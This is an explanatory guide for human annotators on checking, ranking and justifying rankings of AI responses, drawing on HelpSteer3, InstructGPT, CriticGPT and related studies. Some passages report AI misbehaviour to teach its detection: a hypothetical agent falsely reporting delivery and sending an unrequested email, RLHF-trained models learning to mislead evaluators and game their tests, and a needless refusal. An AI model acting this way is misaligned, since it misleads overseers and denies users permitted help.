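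A flat refusal is easy to spot. Of the ten types of error that Hosking and colleagues studied, crowdworkers agreed most about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least about factual errors (0.64). It is harder to decide whether a refusal was necessary. The annotator can try to name the harm that a full answer would do. If someone asks how to kill a frozen program and the model declines to discuss killing, a full answer would do no harm, so the refusal is a fault. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, a model that declines because its knowledge ends before the event in question loses no points if it explains this correctly.

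A response can also answer a related question instead of the one the user asked. For example, a user asks how long bread keeps in the freezer and gets good advice on how to wrap and thaw it. Every sentence is true, so a fact check won't reveal the problem. To catch it, the annotator can write down the question the response answers and compare it with the prompt.

Code may pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, the user wants a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`. This works for a file inside the folder and for one in an obviously different place, so two simple tests would pass. But the function would also open files in `/safedir_old`, because their paths start the same way. An annotator can expose such faults by writing tests with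 inputs that are almost right, empty or extreme.

Agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email account, can fail in ways that the final message may not show. Suppose the user asks an agent to email the lunch request to all 12 people. Three emails bounce, but the agent reports that everyone has received the request. Or all 12 emails arrive, but the agent also emails the restaurant to dispute the service charge without being asked. The annotator needs the log of the agent's actions and, if possible, the sent folder. The annotator can then find the false claim by checking the agent's report against the log, and the extra email by checking the log against the user's request.

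Several of these failures are visible only to someone who knows the subject. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts examined answers about research papers, and all ten found incorrect answers without any prompting. Some answers were completely wrong, while others had the main ideas right but the wrong values or terms, or subtly misread the paper. Many experts also found answers that misunderstood a basic scientific principle or treated two technical concepts as one. A general annotator would probably find such answers convincing.

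### How often people miss them

Confident writing makes factual errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with authority, then carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves and compared their marks with those of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors and too few departures from the information in the prompt, and missed more of both in the assertive responses. Most of them were paying attention, since they gave lower ratings to responses written for a different prompt over 97% of the time. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but we can't tell from this whether people reward confidence or good responses sound more confident.

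Training on such judgements can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary RLHF methods to train models to answer questions about long passages and write programs. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The share they approved rose after training by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for answers and 14.3 for programs, although the work was hardly more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users.

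The models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. In a pilot study for the programming task, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of, and it made fewer of the common errors that people look for. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But the workers Dzieza interviewed described shrinking time limits, so the short deadlines are realistic.

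More time doesn't completely solve the problem. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The models still caught far more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame the short review time, then gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

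Recent studies of other kinds of checking find similar gaps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, after the same pool of workers had more practice, individuals were right 82.7% of the time. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

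Looking things up can strengthen a mistaken belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants, who knew that the system was usually right, became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, after their research. An annotator can guard against this by searching for evidence against a claim as well as evidence for it.

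Judging is still often easier than answering. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions less accurately than the models did, but improved on the models' answers when reviewing them. On one set of mathematics problems, a small model got 46.1% right and the people reviewing its answers got 53.1%. The reviewers were still wrong almost half the time, so people can improve on a model's answers without being reliable judges of them.

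### Help from model-written critiques

One remedy is to give the annotator a critique written by a model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had such critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, using code with known faults. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those rankings to train the critic.

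On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks other than programming. But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead an annotator to mark down a correct response. Contractors who edited a model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

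A critique that finds no fault is weak evidence that a response is correct. The checker in *To Err Is Human* found only 60% of 90 mistakes planted in papers. It did best on mathematics and formulas, at 66.7%, and worst on cross-references, at 53.8%. This checker is old by 2026 standards, and newer models probably find more, but an annotator still can't tell from a clean report which faults the model missed.

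The form of the help matters too. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that searches the web and is right 87.7% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences about which it was least certain, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. They gave these sentences to different groups of workers and showed each group a different part of the model's output.

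Workers who saw only the search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for workers without help. They did better when the model's own verdict was correct and no worse when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was correct, reaching 86%. But they did worse than workers without help when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the model judged the sentences it was confident about and several people with quotations judged the rest.

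Reading arguments for both sides may also help people when the model is wrong. Recchia and colleagues had some participants read arguments for both possible answers to a question before discussing it with GPT-4. This improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall.

An annotator who may use a critique should therefore mark the response first and then treat each point in the critique as a claim to check. For the lunch prompt, for example, an annotator can use a calculator to confirm in seconds a critique of B that reads "the share should be £9.35", but one that reads "all figures are correct" may lead the annotator to skip the calculation. The experts in *EduPanel* seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI system's, whether or not those were correct. This protected them from its errors but also meant that they gained little from its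 correct ratings.

Some projects, including HelpSteer3, rule out this kind of help. Those that allow it need to keep testing whether it works. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the more practised workers, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate.

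## Putting the responses in order

The annotator now has marks for all four lunch responses and a note of what each fault leads to. The weighted scores are 16 for A, 13 for C, 11 for B and 6 for D, which gives the order A, C, B, D. Working out the order from the faults and then comparing it with the scores is safer than copying the score order, because copying gives the annotator no way to tell whether the weights suit these responses.

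### From rough groups to one order

The annotator starts by sorting the responses into rough groups by their worst failure. A has no failures, C has only minor ones, and B and D have serious ones. The annotator then directly compares responses in the same group. B leaves the user £4.20 short and D £10.20 short, so B goes above D, and the provisional order is A, C, B, D.

Next, the annotator rechecks each pair of neighbours, especially where two groups meet, because a response in the wrong group never gets compared with the responses it belongs with. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) describes a similar risk in a survey on where academics prefer to publish. The survey mostly paired venues of similar rank to save participants' time, but the paper notes that using prior information in this way could introduce bias. In the lunch example, the annotator rechecks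 C and B. C stays above B because the user can shorten and soften C in seconds, but may never notice the wrong share in B.

The annotator also looks for cycles, in which each response beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose the annotator prefers B to C for its tone, C to D because its figures are right, and D to B because D's share and total at least agree with each other. Each reason sounds sensible, but no order can satisfy all three preferences. The cycle arises because the annotator has used a different standard for each pair. The annotator can remove it by applying one standard to all three responses, such as how much money the user would lose. The user would lose nothing with C, £4.20 with B and £10.20 with D, so the order is C, B, D.

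Comparing only neighbouring responses won't reveal a cycle, so the annotator should also compare responses that are two places apart. With four responses, also comparing the first with the last covers every pair. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of models as judges, lists cycles among the known weaknesses of relative judgements. Another weakness is that a preference between two responses can change depending on which other responses are in the set.

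Some designers ask for the overall preference first. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, raters listened to two recordings and gave an overall verdict, which they could not change once they saw the six qualities they had to rate next. The researchers wanted to avoid overloading the raters and to keep them from making up reasons afterwards. This order suits speech, where the immediate impression is much of what matters. For the lunch message, an immediate verdict would probably favour B, which is the friendliest response and has the least visible fault.

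### The cost of a longer list

The number of pairs in a list of $K$ responses is

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

so four responses form 6 pairs, six form 15 and nine form 36. Going from four responses to nine slightly more than doubles the reading but multiplies the pairs by six.

An annotator can rank nine responses with at most 11 direct comparisons instead of comparing all 36 pairs. The annotator first sorts them into three groups of three, then makes at most three comparisons within each group and one across each of the two borders between groups. The remaining results follow from the order, provided that the groups are right and there are no cycles.

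A study of much longer lists suggests that such inferences are mostly sound. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked experts to compare Chinese paintings in sets of 50. The experts judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each set. In a test of this shortcut, the order from 612 pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the order from all 1,225. The researchers warn that judging too few pairs removes the comparisons that separate paintings of similar quality.

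The bigger problem with a long list is probably attention. By the time an annotator reaches the ninth response, they may have forgotten details of the second, so written notes on each response become more important. The InstructGPT labelers rated each response separately before they ranked the whole set. Mistakes also affect more pairs in a long list, since an annotator who misreads one response can get eight pairs wrong in a list of nine, compared with three in a list of four.

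### Rankings, scores, pairs and best-worst choices

A stack ranking is one of several ways to record a comparison. With four responses, the main formats work like this:

| Format | What the annotator does | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack ranking | Puts all four in order | The winner of all six pairs | How far apart the responses are, and whether any of them is good |
| Separate scores | Gives each response a number on a fixed scale | How good each response is | The order of responses with equal scores |
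| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two, up to six times | The winner of each pair shown, and any cycles | How good either response is |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of the four | The winner of five pairs | The order of the middle two |

Best-worst choice is quick, but for the lunch prompt it would leave out the hardest judgement. Picking A as the best and D as the worst settles every pair except B and C. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) uses the format to place many texts on one scale, with the score

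$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ was best} - \text{times } i \text{ was worst}}{\text{times } i \text{ appeared}}$$

A text in the middle of one set can move up or down when it appears in other sets. But four responses to one prompt form only one set, in which A scores 1, D scores −1, and B and C tie at 0.

According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), separate scores can be cheaper and easier to collect than pairwise comparisons, but they are inefficient for distinguishing items of similar quality. Costs also depend on how much detail annotators must give with each score. In machine translation, annotators often mark every error in a text, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side costs about a third less than this. However, a ranking alone doesn't give the developer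 a list of errors to fix.

Zhao and colleagues' study is a good test of the two formats because the same experts judged the same paintings both ways. They agreed more on the order when they compared pairs (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they gave scores from 1 to 5 (0.697). One expert's 3 may be another's 4, which isn't a problem in a direct comparison. The advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, so it would probably be small for a criterion like the lunch total.

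Comparisons alone don't show whether the best painting is good. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points to convert the order into scores from 1 to 5. Two conversion methods gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average with the fixed points and 0.282 without them.

### When scores and choices disagree

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. The gap in helpfulness scores usually matched the preference, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

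A scale with only five points is likely to produce ties. On the HelpSteer scale, a 2 for helpfulness means that a response mostly misses what the user wanted but is still slightly useful. Lunch responses B and D could both get that score, although D loses the user more than twice as much money. An engineer who derived preferences from the scores would then have none for that pair. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that preferences derived from score gaps were also relatively poor data for training reward models.

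Helpfulness scores and preferences were about equally good as training data when the researchers used each as collected. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model favours the better response, a model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0, and the best model trained only on preferences reached 92.7. A model trained first on the scores and then on the preferences reached 93.7.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a much larger conflict. The study collected scores from 1 to 7 and, independently, choices between pairs of the same responses. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons made by people. That figure overstates the conflict because it includes every case where one method gave a tie and the other didn't. The pairs with conflicting results were also closer in quality than the others, so many of the conflicts may reflect ordinary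 uncertainty.

Some of the conflict arose because people gave higher scores to responses that packed in more information, but preferred the more accurate response when they compared two directly. The evaluation format then affected which system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues built one system using rankings and another using scores, and measured how far each one's win rate exceeded that of the original model. When people judged by comparing responses, the advantage was 11.2 percentage points for the system built on rankings and 5.3 for the one built on scores. When people judged by scoring, the advantages were 4 and 5 points. A team that changes format between training and evaluation could therefore misjudge its progress.

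Collecting both formats, as the InstructGPT and HelpSteer projects did, makes up for some of the weaknesses of each.

### Ties and partial orders

Projects differ on whether annotators should mark a tie when two responses seem equally good. The InstructGPT team encouraged labelers to mark ties. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators no such option, to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder for small differences. The choice of scale can also allow or rule out ties. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a five-point preference scale has a middle point for ties, while the eight-point scale in some early work has none.

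Forcing annotators to choose doesn't remove the uncertainty. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotators' choices averaged roughly zero, meaning no overall preference, for 22% of the samples, and the researchers left these out of training. Under Wang and colleagues' guidelines for HelpSteer3, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem tied. This makes annotators more consistent, but an engineer who sees "slightly better" can't tell a real preference from a tie-break unless the annotator explains the choice in the rationale.

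Another solution is a partial order, which leaves some pairs undecided. An annotator who couldn't choose between B and D could still rank A above C and both above B and D, which settles five of the six pairs. *RESCUE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a partial order is often better training data than a full order. People struggle to agree on a full order, and a partial order lets engineers train on only the clearest pairs.

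The RESCUE experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain why. Each prompt came with five responses, one written by a person. The researchers ranked the human response first, then the model responses with the right answer, then those with the wrong one. Training on these three groups gave an average accuracy of 86.35%, compared with 85.15% for the better of two methods that ranked all five responses individually and 84.57% for training on the human responses alone.

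Those full orders came from a similarity measure and from GPT-3.5, so the experiment can't show how well a person's careful full order would have worked. It does suggest that guessing the order of close pairs is no better than leaving them undecided. Accuracy also stopped rising after three or four responses per prompt, and the researchers think noise in the ranking may be the cause. This is another reason to doubt that long lists are worth the effort, though the evidence comes from one small model on a narrow task.

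### How much better

In the HelpSteer3 guidelines, preference strength depends on the gap between the two helpfulness scores:

| Verdict | Helpfulness scores | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 to 1 point apart | The difference is minor or a matter of taste |
| Better | 1 to 2 points apart | Both are correct, but one is significantly clearer |
| Much better | At least 2 points apart | One is entirely correct and the other has a major mistake |
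| Neither response is valid | Both score 1 or 2 | Neither follows the instructions or gives a correct answer |

The ranges overlap, so the annotator has to use judgement. Suppose the lunch responses get helpfulness scores of 5 for A, 4 for C, and 2 for both B and D. A and C are one point apart, which allows "slightly better" or "better". But the guidelines also reserve "much better" for cases where one response follows all the instructions and the other doesn't. C exceeds the word limit by eight words, so taken literally, this rule calls for "much better", which conflicts with the one-point gap. "Better" is a reasonable compromise because the breach is small.

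C and B are two points apart. "Better" fits here too, because C has faults of its own and isn't "entirely correct". B and D have the same score, so B is only slightly better than D.

Under the guidelines, "neither response is valid" is only for egregious failures. It wouldn't fit a comparison of just B and D, even though both score low enough for it, because B has the right total and its message is usable apart from one figure. Overusing the verdict also wastes work, because Wang and colleagues discarded a whole HelpSteer3 sample if even one annotator chose it.

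Strong preferences are probably more reliable than slight ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to their own questions, and ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first chosen "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had chosen "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the "much better" pairs to test their models. With so few comparisons, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

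The strength of a preference also depends on who is judging. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI most often chose "better", while those from Translated gave more verdicts near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier, so the responses were closer in quality. An engineer who combines the two groups' verdicts shouldn't assume that "better" means the same in both.

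### When criteria conflict

An annotator sometimes has to choose between a more helpful response and a more truthful one. The InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness first for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for evaluation. The evaluation instructions made an exception, in which the more helpful response should still rank higher if all of these conditions hold:

- it is much more helpful
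- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task is not in a high-stakes area, such as medicine, law or loan applications.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One response explains the whole job but adds a false remark about the history of carpets. The other correctly advises blotting the stain with cold water and stops there. The first response ranks higher under the training instructions, and also under the evaluation instructions because it meets all three conditions. But if the question were about medicine for a child, a thorough response with a small false claim would rank below a shorter one that was entirely true.

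The evaluation instructions also cover responses that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. The labeler gives the lower rank to the response more likely to harm the user, or marks a tie if it isn't clear which one that is. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labelers ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

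The HelpSteer3 guidelines instead list the axes in order of priority. Overall helpfulness comes first, followed by correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity, then length, then complexity of language. Within correctness, the annotator looks first at how well each response follows the instructions and how accurate it is. If a question has a false premise or no definite answer, the response that points this out should generally rank higher.

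This list mainly helps when two responses are equally helpful. Its first item is the helpfulness score, which already takes all the other axes into account, so an annotator has to weigh accuracy against clarity before using the list. Harmlessness isn't on the list, but annotators also had instructions to skip prompts that asked for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice, where the hardest conflicts between help and harm tend to arise.

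### Weighing faults instead of counting them

For the lunch prompt, the order based on the faults matches the weighted scores. It doesn't match a simple count of the criteria that each response meets:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score out of 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| Criteria met out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If every criterion has equal weight, B moves above C, and C ties with D. B fails only one criterion and C fails two, but B's failure costs the user money, while neither of C's affects the figures. Counting failures treats "so pay up" as if it were as serious as a wrong share, and it ties C, whose figures are all correct, with D, whose figures are all wrong.

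The order of B and C depends on only three weights. B loses the points for the share, while C loses those for the word limit and politeness, so

$$S_C - S_B = w_{\text{share}} - (w_{\text{words}} + w_{\text{polite}}) = 5 - (2 + 1) = 2$$

C stays ahead of B as long as the share's weight is greater than the other two weights combined. With equal weights, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so B wins.

A count also depends on how finely the writer divided the rubric. Splitting politeness into "has a greeting" and "has no rude phrase" would make C lose another point in an unweighted count, even though the response hadn't changed. A writer who splits a criterion can avoid this by dividing its weight between the parts.

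Sensible weights can still give the wrong order, because the writer chose them before seeing every way a response could fail. For example, the polite 70-word response that has both figures right but no message to the team scores 11, the same as B, yet an annotator should rank it above B.

The annotator should also rank responses against their scores if one has an important fault that the rubric doesn't cover, such as an invented bank account number, or if the user's situation makes a minor criterion decisive. If the user had to use the form that cuts off text after 60 words, C would still score 13, but the annotator could reasonably rank it below B.

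An annotator's reason for departing from the score order has to come from the user's request, not the annotator's taste. The annotator also has to record the reason, or a reviewer who sees 13 points ranked below 11 will assume it is a mistake. A note for the form example could read: "C scores 13 and B scores 11, but B ranks higher because the form cuts off C before the message." If a project requires annotators to follow the scores exactly, they can submit that order and flag the problem. When several annotators depart from the scores in the same way, the rubric's writer should probably change the weights.

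## Writing a rationale that someone else can check

The annotator has ranked the lunch responses A, C, B, D and now has to explain the ranking. A good explanation lets a reviewer confirm the judgement from the prompt and the responses alone.

### Explaining a score and explaining a preference

The HelpSteer3 annotators explained the helpfulness score of each response, and then separately explained which response they preferred. Wang and colleagues set different rules for the two texts:

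| | Rationale for one response's score | Rationale for a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 to 10 sentences, 50 to 250 words | Typically 1 or 2 sentences, 10 to 50 words |
| Opening | "The response is slightly helpful", or "not", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" | "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2", with "slightly" or "much" if needed |
| The other response | The annotator must not mention it | The annotator names both responses |

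Annotators had to write both texts in complete sentences without spelling or grammar errors. They also had to avoid vague statements, lists, first-person phrases such as "I think that", and links to pages they used to check facts.

Under these rules, a rationale for B's helpfulness score of 2 could read:

> The response is slightly helpful. It gives the correct total of £112.20 and a friendly one-sentence message, and it stays within the 60-word limit. However, the message gives each person's share as £9.00, and £112.20 divided by 12 is £9.35. Twelve payments of £9.00 come to £108.00, so a user who sends it will be £4.20 short.

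The guidelines don't explain the ban on mentioning the other response, but it's probably there because a score has to make sense on its own. "B is more accurate than D" doesn't explain why B gets a 2 instead of a 4, and it doesn't help an engineer who later sees B without D. Wang and colleagues had a practical use for scores that stand alone, because the method they used to train some of their reward models works on a single response as well as a pair.

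The fixed opening sentences deal with a problem in the earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. Its guidelines said little about how to write a justification, so annotators put the verdict in different places. It was only in the first sentence in 57.6% of the justifications, in both the first and the last in 27.5%, and only in the last in 7.3%. The other 7.6% had no verdict. Some of these listed the strengths and weaknesses of each response without comparing them, and others said the responses were equal, although annotators didn't have that option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted software to be able to find the verdict, so they left out the justifications that had none. They considered asking a language model to rewrite them, but decided that the extra data wasn't worth the risk of invented content.

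The rule against links means a reviewer can't click through to the annotator's source. The annotator can make up for this by stating the fact precisely enough to search for. A reviewer can confirm "Spain won the final in Berlin on 14 July 2024" in a few seconds, but would have to check every detail if the annotator wrote only "the response has the wrong details".

### A weak and a strong rationale for C over B

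The comparison between C and B is the hardest in the lunch example. This is a weak rationale for it:

> Response C is better than Response B. I think C is more accurate and detailed, and it gives the user a clearer answer overall.

This one is much stronger, and at 47 words it still fits the HelpSteer3 limit:

> Response C is better than Response B because C's message gives the correct amount, £9.35 (£112.20 divided by 12), while B's gives £9.00, which leaves £4.20 unpaid. B is shorter and friendlier, but C's length and tone are lesser faults that the user can easily fix.

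A defensible comparison has six parts. The weak rationale has the first and only a hint of the second:

| Part | Weak rationale | Strong rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and its strength | C is "better" | C is "better" |
| Deciding difference | "More accurate", with no fact named | The share that each person should pay |
| Evidence, and where it is | None | £112.20 divided by 12 is £9.35, and B's message has £9.00 |
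| Consequence for the user | None | £4.20 of the bill is unpaid |
| Best point of the losing response | None | B is shorter and friendlier |
| Why that point doesn't outweigh the difference | None | The user can easily fix C's length and tone |

The weak rationale is right that C is more accurate, but a reviewer would have to redo the comparison to find out how. It also lists "detailed" as a strength of C, although the extra detail put C over the word limit.

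The strength of the verdict should match the reasons given after it. The strong rationale lists two faults in C, which fits a verdict of "better" but not "much better".

An annotator can find the deciding difference by imagining the responses without it. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) uses a similar test for single words, in which annotators labelled sentences and then marked each word whose removal would make them less confident in their label. In the lunch example, if B had asked for £9.35, it would have no faults and would rank above C, so the share decides the order. Tone does not decide it, because C would still rank above B if the only change were that C was polite.

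The evidence should be easy to find. In a two-sentence response, "B's message" is precise enough, and it distinguishes the message from the total B also gives, which is correct. In a long report or a program, the annotator should name the section, step or line, or quote a few words that a reviewer can search for.

An engineer needs the consequence to judge how serious the fault is. Without it, "£9.00 instead of £9.35" could look like harmless rounding. Mentioning the losing response's best point shows that the annotator noticed it. If the rationale doesn't mention that B is friendlier, a reviewer who sees this can't tell whether the annotator weighed B's tone or overlooked it. If the losing response has no advantage worth mentioning, the annotator can leave out the last two parts.

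*RORA* (2024), a study of how to evaluate written explanations, asked people whether an explanation justified the given answer and, if so, how much it added beyond restating the question and the answer. The same two questions make a useful final check on a rationale. People scored an explanation −1 if it didn't justify the answer, and otherwise from 0, for adding nothing, to 3. "C is better than B because it answers the prompt better" would probably get a 0 at most. The strong rationale adds the calculation, the loss and the trade-off.

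### Explaining an order of four

Four responses form six pairs, but the annotator doesn't have to write six rationales. One for each neighbouring pair is enough, which means three for four responses and eight for nine. For the lunch responses, the other two could be:

> Response A is better than Response C. Both have the right total and share, but C is eight words over the limit, and its phrase "pay up" may annoy colleagues. C shows its working, but the user did not ask for it.

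> Response B is slightly better than Response D because B's message leaves £4.20 unpaid, while D's leaves £10.20. D's total and share agree with each other, but both leave out the service charge.

A reviewer can work out the remaining pairs from these. A ranks above B because A, like C, asks for the right share. C ranks above D for the same reason, and D's message leaves even more of the bill unpaid than B's.

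Reasons for ranking adjacent pairs don't always explain the rest of the order. Suppose the annotator ranks one story above a second for its plot, and the second above a third for its style. Neither reason explains why the first story ranks above the third, which may have the best plot. The annotator should write a rationale for that pair too, or recheck the order, because they may have applied a different standard to each of the first two comparisons.

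If the project asks for rationales for the scores, the annotator writes those separately. Four responses then require only seven short texts, four for the scores and three for the order.

### How rationales go wrong

Each of these rationales supports the right verdict, C over B, and each has a different problem:

| Problem | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic praise | "C is a helpful, well-written answer." | Look for a fact that the prompt or the response can confirm |
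| A reason that fits either response | "C includes the service charge in the total." | Swap the letters and see if the sentence is still true |
| A reason that contradicts the marks | "C is more concise." | Compare it with the marks, which show that C is over the word limit |
| A criterion outside the rubric | "C shows its working." | Look for the requirement in the rubric and the prompt |
| A reason invented after the choice | "C has the right share", from someone who chose C before checking the share | The text alone can't reveal it |

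Generic reasons can make up a large part of a dataset. CoS-E is a collection of written explanations for answers to common-sense questions. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that one misspelled sentence, "Rivers flow trough valleys", is the explanation for 119 of the 1,221 questions in one part of CoS-E.

Even official examples can be vague. In the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, one sample compares two explanations of photosynthesis. The reason given for preferring the first is its "style and formatting" and additional facts, none of which are named. The justification could have included the fact that only the first response names the Calvin cycle, the stage in which plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar. In another sample, about the benefits of renewable energy, the verdict is "better", but the reason begins "One could consider", which sounds more like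 "slightly better".

A third sample is much easier to check. The prompt was to list four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The justification is that the second response uses capital letters and has false facts about respiration. Any reader can confirm the capital letters at a glance. The factual error would be easier to check if the justification named it. The error is the claim that more respiration releases more oxygen, when respiration uses oxygen up.

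An annotator can sometimes use a criterion outside the rubric. If a response contains an invented bank account number, the annotator should mention it even if the rubric doesn't. The rationale should then say that the rubric doesn't cover this fault and explain how it affects the user's request. "C shows its working" doesn't justify going outside the rubric, because the user asked for a total and one sentence.

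### Reasons invented after the choice

People often give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choice by differences that did not exist, and none of them mentioned position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes this experiment and tests whether people do something similar when they compare AI responses.

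Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs of responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the response they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that said they had selected it. The participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps. Their explanations fell into four groups:

| Explanation after a swap | Number | Share |
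|---|---|---|
| Points out that this is the wrong response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Praises something in the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One pair of responses answered the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose the one about the planet Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate".

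Explanations written after an unnoticed swap were as long as ordinary ones and took about as long to write, so a reviewer couldn't have spotted them by length or writing time. But about a third of all the explanations still described the original choice, which suggests that many people remembered something about it.

Annotators on professional projects may do better than Wu's participants, who saw only one response while they wrote, because professional tools often keep both responses on the screen. Language models also did the first sorting of the participants' explanations, although Wu checked the results by hand.

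The experiment suggests that the project should keep all the responses visible while annotators write, and that annotators should note the deciding difference before they choose a winner. Wu similarly recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. The finished rationale can still open with the verdict, because it doesn't have to follow the order in which the annotator worked.

A checkable reason is useful even if the annotator thought of it afterwards. If an annotator picked C over B on a whim and only then noticed B's wrong share, a reviewer can still confirm that £112.20 divided by 12 is £9.35, so the reason supports the ranking. A reviewer can't check in this way whether one message "feels warmer". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form preferences on the spot from cues in the task, and that this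 is common in judgements about values. Rationales for such judgements therefore need more scrutiny than rationales based on arithmetic.

### What annotators write about

To see what HelpSteer3 annotators cared about, Wang and colleagues searched the preference rationales for keywords, such as "accurate" or "missing" for correctness and "clear" or "repetitive" for coherence. They compared the results with those for HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators had no limit of one or two sentences:

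| | HelpSteer3-Preference | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 49.5% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Mean length in characters | 215 | 483 |

HelpSteer3's annotators wrote rationales less than half as long, so they had less room to mention correctness. Their lower percentages don't mean that they cared less about it. A short limit makes rationales quicker to write and read, but it probably also makes annotators leave out some true reasons.

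Correctness words also appear more often in rationales for science prompts (62.4%) and code prompts (55.1%) than in those for general prompts (49.4%), which include requests for stories. The figure for prompts in languages other than English is 41.9%, but those rationales average only 144 characters.

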